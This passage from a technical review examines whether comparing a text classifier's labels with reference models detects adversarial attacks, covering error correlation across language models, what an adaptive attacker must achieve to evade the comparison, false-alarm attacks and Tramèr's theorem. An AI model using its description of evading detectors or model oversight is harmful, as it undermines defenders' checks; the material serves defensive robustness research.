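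The training data offer a more general explanation. Yuan and colleagues measured how strongly words are associated with each label in the film reviews. "Toilet" was associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones, presumably because both words are rare in the dataset. Any model trained on those reviews, whatever its architecture, could learn to treat "bathroom" as evidence of a positive review. Reference models trained on other data might not share the mistake, but for each task all 63 models learned from the same training set.

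*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that its attacks on the internal vectors of large language models did not transfer between models, although attacks written in ordinary text are known to. These attacks aimed to elicit harmful answers, so we can infer little from them about transfer rates for classifiers. Still, people who attack a text classifier usually have to edit the text itself, which is the kind of attack that transfers.

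### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Strong references should agree with each other more often on clean text than weak ones do, but they may also share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if wrong answers were chosen at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

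The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. In the smaller group, the paper's regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. In the larger group, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8.

A third test had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

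Different brand names don't guarantee different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A defender who used both as references would gain little over using one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

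κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each choose the correct label 90% of the time on a two-label task. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of texts. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The average κ was higher in the more accurate groups on two sets of difficult questions. κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

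Faulty answer keys might explain part of both findings. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that give the right answer will count as making the same mistake. This would happen most often with the most accurate models. But faulty keys seem unlikely to account for agreement as high as 60%.

More recent studies show how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors had a correlation of 0.591. If N models have errors with an average correlation r, averaging them helps as much as averaging

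N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty models therefore count as 1.65, and no number of further models could raise this above 1.7. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images amount to fewer than three independent voters. The correlation was 0.67 within a model family and still 0.53 between families.

Detecting errors by disagreement is easier than correcting them by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so flagging every answer on which any other model disagrees with the best one would miss at most about a sixth of the best model's errors. It would also raise a false alarm whenever the best model is right and any other is wrong.

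### What shared errors imply for q

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models errors with a common cause. Model j is wrong if the quantity

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

falls below a threshold. U is the same for all models, ξ_j is specific to one model, and both are random draws from a bell curve. The parameter ρ sets how much the models share. Applied to reference models, a very low U would mean a text that tends to fool all of them.

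Suppose an adversarial text fools each reference half the time and ρ is 0.5. The chance that it fools all N references is then exactly 1 / (N + 1), compared with 1 / 2ᴺ if the errors were independent. With two labels, a comparison between the victim and its references would miss these shares of attacks.

| Number of references | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
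| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

To miss fewer than one attack in ten, the defender needs four references if their errors are independent, and ten if we assume a correlation of 0.33 between two references' errors. *Hidden Clones* measured a much higher correlation, 0.53, between families.

In this example, q also counts texts that fool none of the references, so it is twice the share of texts the detector misses. With three references, q would be 0.5, about the same as TREATED's value for RoBERTa, though this may be a coincidence.

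Using different models reduces shared mistakes somewhat. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had models judge a teammate's state from a transcript. Three copies of the same model were all wrong 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Four different Claude models were all wrong about certain teammates 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for copies of the strongest one, even though the mixed group was less accurate on average.

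All of these studies measure ordinary errors, which are only indirect evidence about adversarial ones. Nobody designed the exam questions to exploit a particular model's weaknesses, whereas most attacks on text classifiers use one victim model's outputs to search for edits. Those edits may fool only that model, as Liu and colleagues' test with a retrained BERT suggested.

The percentages from Kim and colleagues also apply only when both models are wrong. Stronger reference models might agree more often when they are wrong and still be fooled together less often, because each is fooled less often. The BERT models' resistance to attacks on smaller networks suggests this may be so. Settling the question for today's large models would require attacking one of them and counting how many others give the same wrong label.

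### What an attacker has to achieve

An adaptive attacker doesn't have to rely on accidental transfer. To evade a detector that compares labels, the edited text x′ has to satisfy

F(x′) = R₁(x′) = … = R_N(x′) ≠ F\*(x)

where F is the victim, R₁ to R_N are the references, and F\*(x) is the correct label of the original text. As always, the edits must preserve the meaning.

This is harder than fooling the victim alone, but how much harder depends on the references. Dong and colleagues' tests suggested that similar models are easier to fool together, and TREATED's references could be similar in this sense because they share layers. Detectors without references can be evaded too. RDE, for example, catches fewer attacks that continue past the decision boundary, even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

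Keeping the references secret helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues found that adversarial examples made against a small group of models transferred better to models outside the group than examples made against a single model did.

An attacker may also want the detector to raise false alarms. In Rusert's RedHerring tests, attacks designed to do this lowered the accuracy of three detectors by an average of 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset.

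### A comparison from ballot images

A computer vision method called barrier zones closely resembles label comparison. It accepts a label only if all models agree and otherwise rejects the input. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small images of ballot bubbles that a classifier must read as blank or filled.

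Acharya and colleagues paired two models with low transfer between them. When images from one of their attacks were printed and scanned, those made against the first model fooled the second 0.8% of the time, and those made against the second fooled the first 4.6% of the time. For text, the lowest transfer rate between architectures in Yuan and colleagues' table is 16.9%. The same image attack also failed against all eight combinations of two to six models. However, the paper describes the attack as succeeding on individual models, so it may not have targeted the combination as a whole. Acharya and colleagues conclude that none of the defenses they tested is completely robust.

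They also report that the pair reached 100% accuracy on clean images, but they list the two models as 99.6% and 99.3% accurate on the same data. A pair that must agree can't be right more often than its weaker member. The 100% figure makes sense if it counts rejected images as correct. In that case, the models never made the same mistake but disagreed on about 1.1% of clean images, which is the false positive rate.

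Reading bubbles is also much easier than judging a film review, where classifiers often disagree without any attack. TREATED's references for RoBERTa disagreed on clean texts about ten times as often as the ballot models did. The ballot results show that requiring agreement can work when models are nearly perfect on clean inputs and share few weaknesses, but text classifiers seldom meet either condition.

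### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the victim model and its detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean input up to distance ε if it labels that input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly.

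By the theorem, anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects an input, is at least as accurate on clean inputs, and is equally robust up to distance ε/2.

1. Run the system on the incoming input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted input. If there is none, guess.

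Suppose distance is the number of changed words and the system is robust to four changes. An attacker changes two words of "a moving story with a superb cast", and the system rejects the result. The new classifier then searches all texts that differ from the rejected one in at most two words. The search always finds an accepted text, because the original is among them and the system accepts it. It might find a different accepted text first, but that text is at most two changes from the rejected one and so within four changes of the original, where the system's label is guaranteed to be right.

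The distance is halved because the attacker uses one half and the search uses the other. Likewise, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

The classifier is inefficient because it has to search for an accepted input nearby, which for images is an intractable optimization problem. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, changing two words in the seven-word sentence above gives about 19 billion possible texts, and changing ten words in a 161-word review gives about 10⁶⁰. If each word had only 50 permitted replacements, the sentence would have about 53,000 variants, which a computer could check, but the review would still have far too many to check.

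Such a slow classifier is still informative, because it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust image classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one has probably not been tested against a strong enough attack. This argument gives reason to doubt the detector but doesn't prove that it fails, since unlimited searching might help in ways that nobody has found.

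Tramèr applied this test to 14 published image detectors, and the claims for 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best available. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a given distance. The theorem then implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several. Results for defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best guaranteed accuracy was 37% for a detector at one distance and 39% for a classifier at half that distance.

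### How far the result carries over to text

The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning a direct route is never longer than a detour. The number of changed words and the number of changed characters both qualify. Half of an odd limit is rounded down, so a system robust to three changed words gives a classifier robust to one.

These edit counts ignore meaning. Changing "good" to "bad" in a review is a single edit, but the result is an honest review with a different correct label. No useful detector can be robust to every small edit, because it would have to reject the new review or wrongly keep the old label.

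Attacks on text usually have to preserve meaning, but similarity in meaning doesn't obey the triangle inequality. "Amusing" can become "funny", and "funny" can become "strange", but "amusing" doesn't mean "strange". If the classifier receives "funny" and searches for a similar text, it may find "strange", which the guarantee for "amusing" doesn't cover. Tramèr notes a comparable problem for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch, and leaves such cases open.

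One repair is to measure distance by the number of permitted swaps, such as those between listed synonyms. This is a proper distance if every swap is allowed in both directions, and the theorem then applies. But the detector must be robust to two swaps for the classifier to be robust to one, and two swaps can be enough to turn "amusing" into "strange".

For detectors that publish error rates, Tramèr estimates robust accuracy as at least

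1 − (FPR + share of attacks missed + victim's error rate on clean inputs)

TREATED's F1 of 95% for the CNN on IMDB corresponds to about 5% for each of the first two terms, and a similar CNN in Mozes and colleagues' tests mislabeled 14% of clean reviews. Subtracting all three from 100% gives an accuracy of at least 76%. If these rates held for every attack up to some number of word swaps, then a classifier, though perhaps a very slow one, could reach that accuracy against any attack limited to half as many swaps. Mozes and colleagues' CNN was 10.2% accurate under PWWS, though that attack had no limit on the number of swaps.

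Zhu, Gu and colleagues don't claim such a classifier, and error rates from five attacks that ignored the reference models wouldn't support one.
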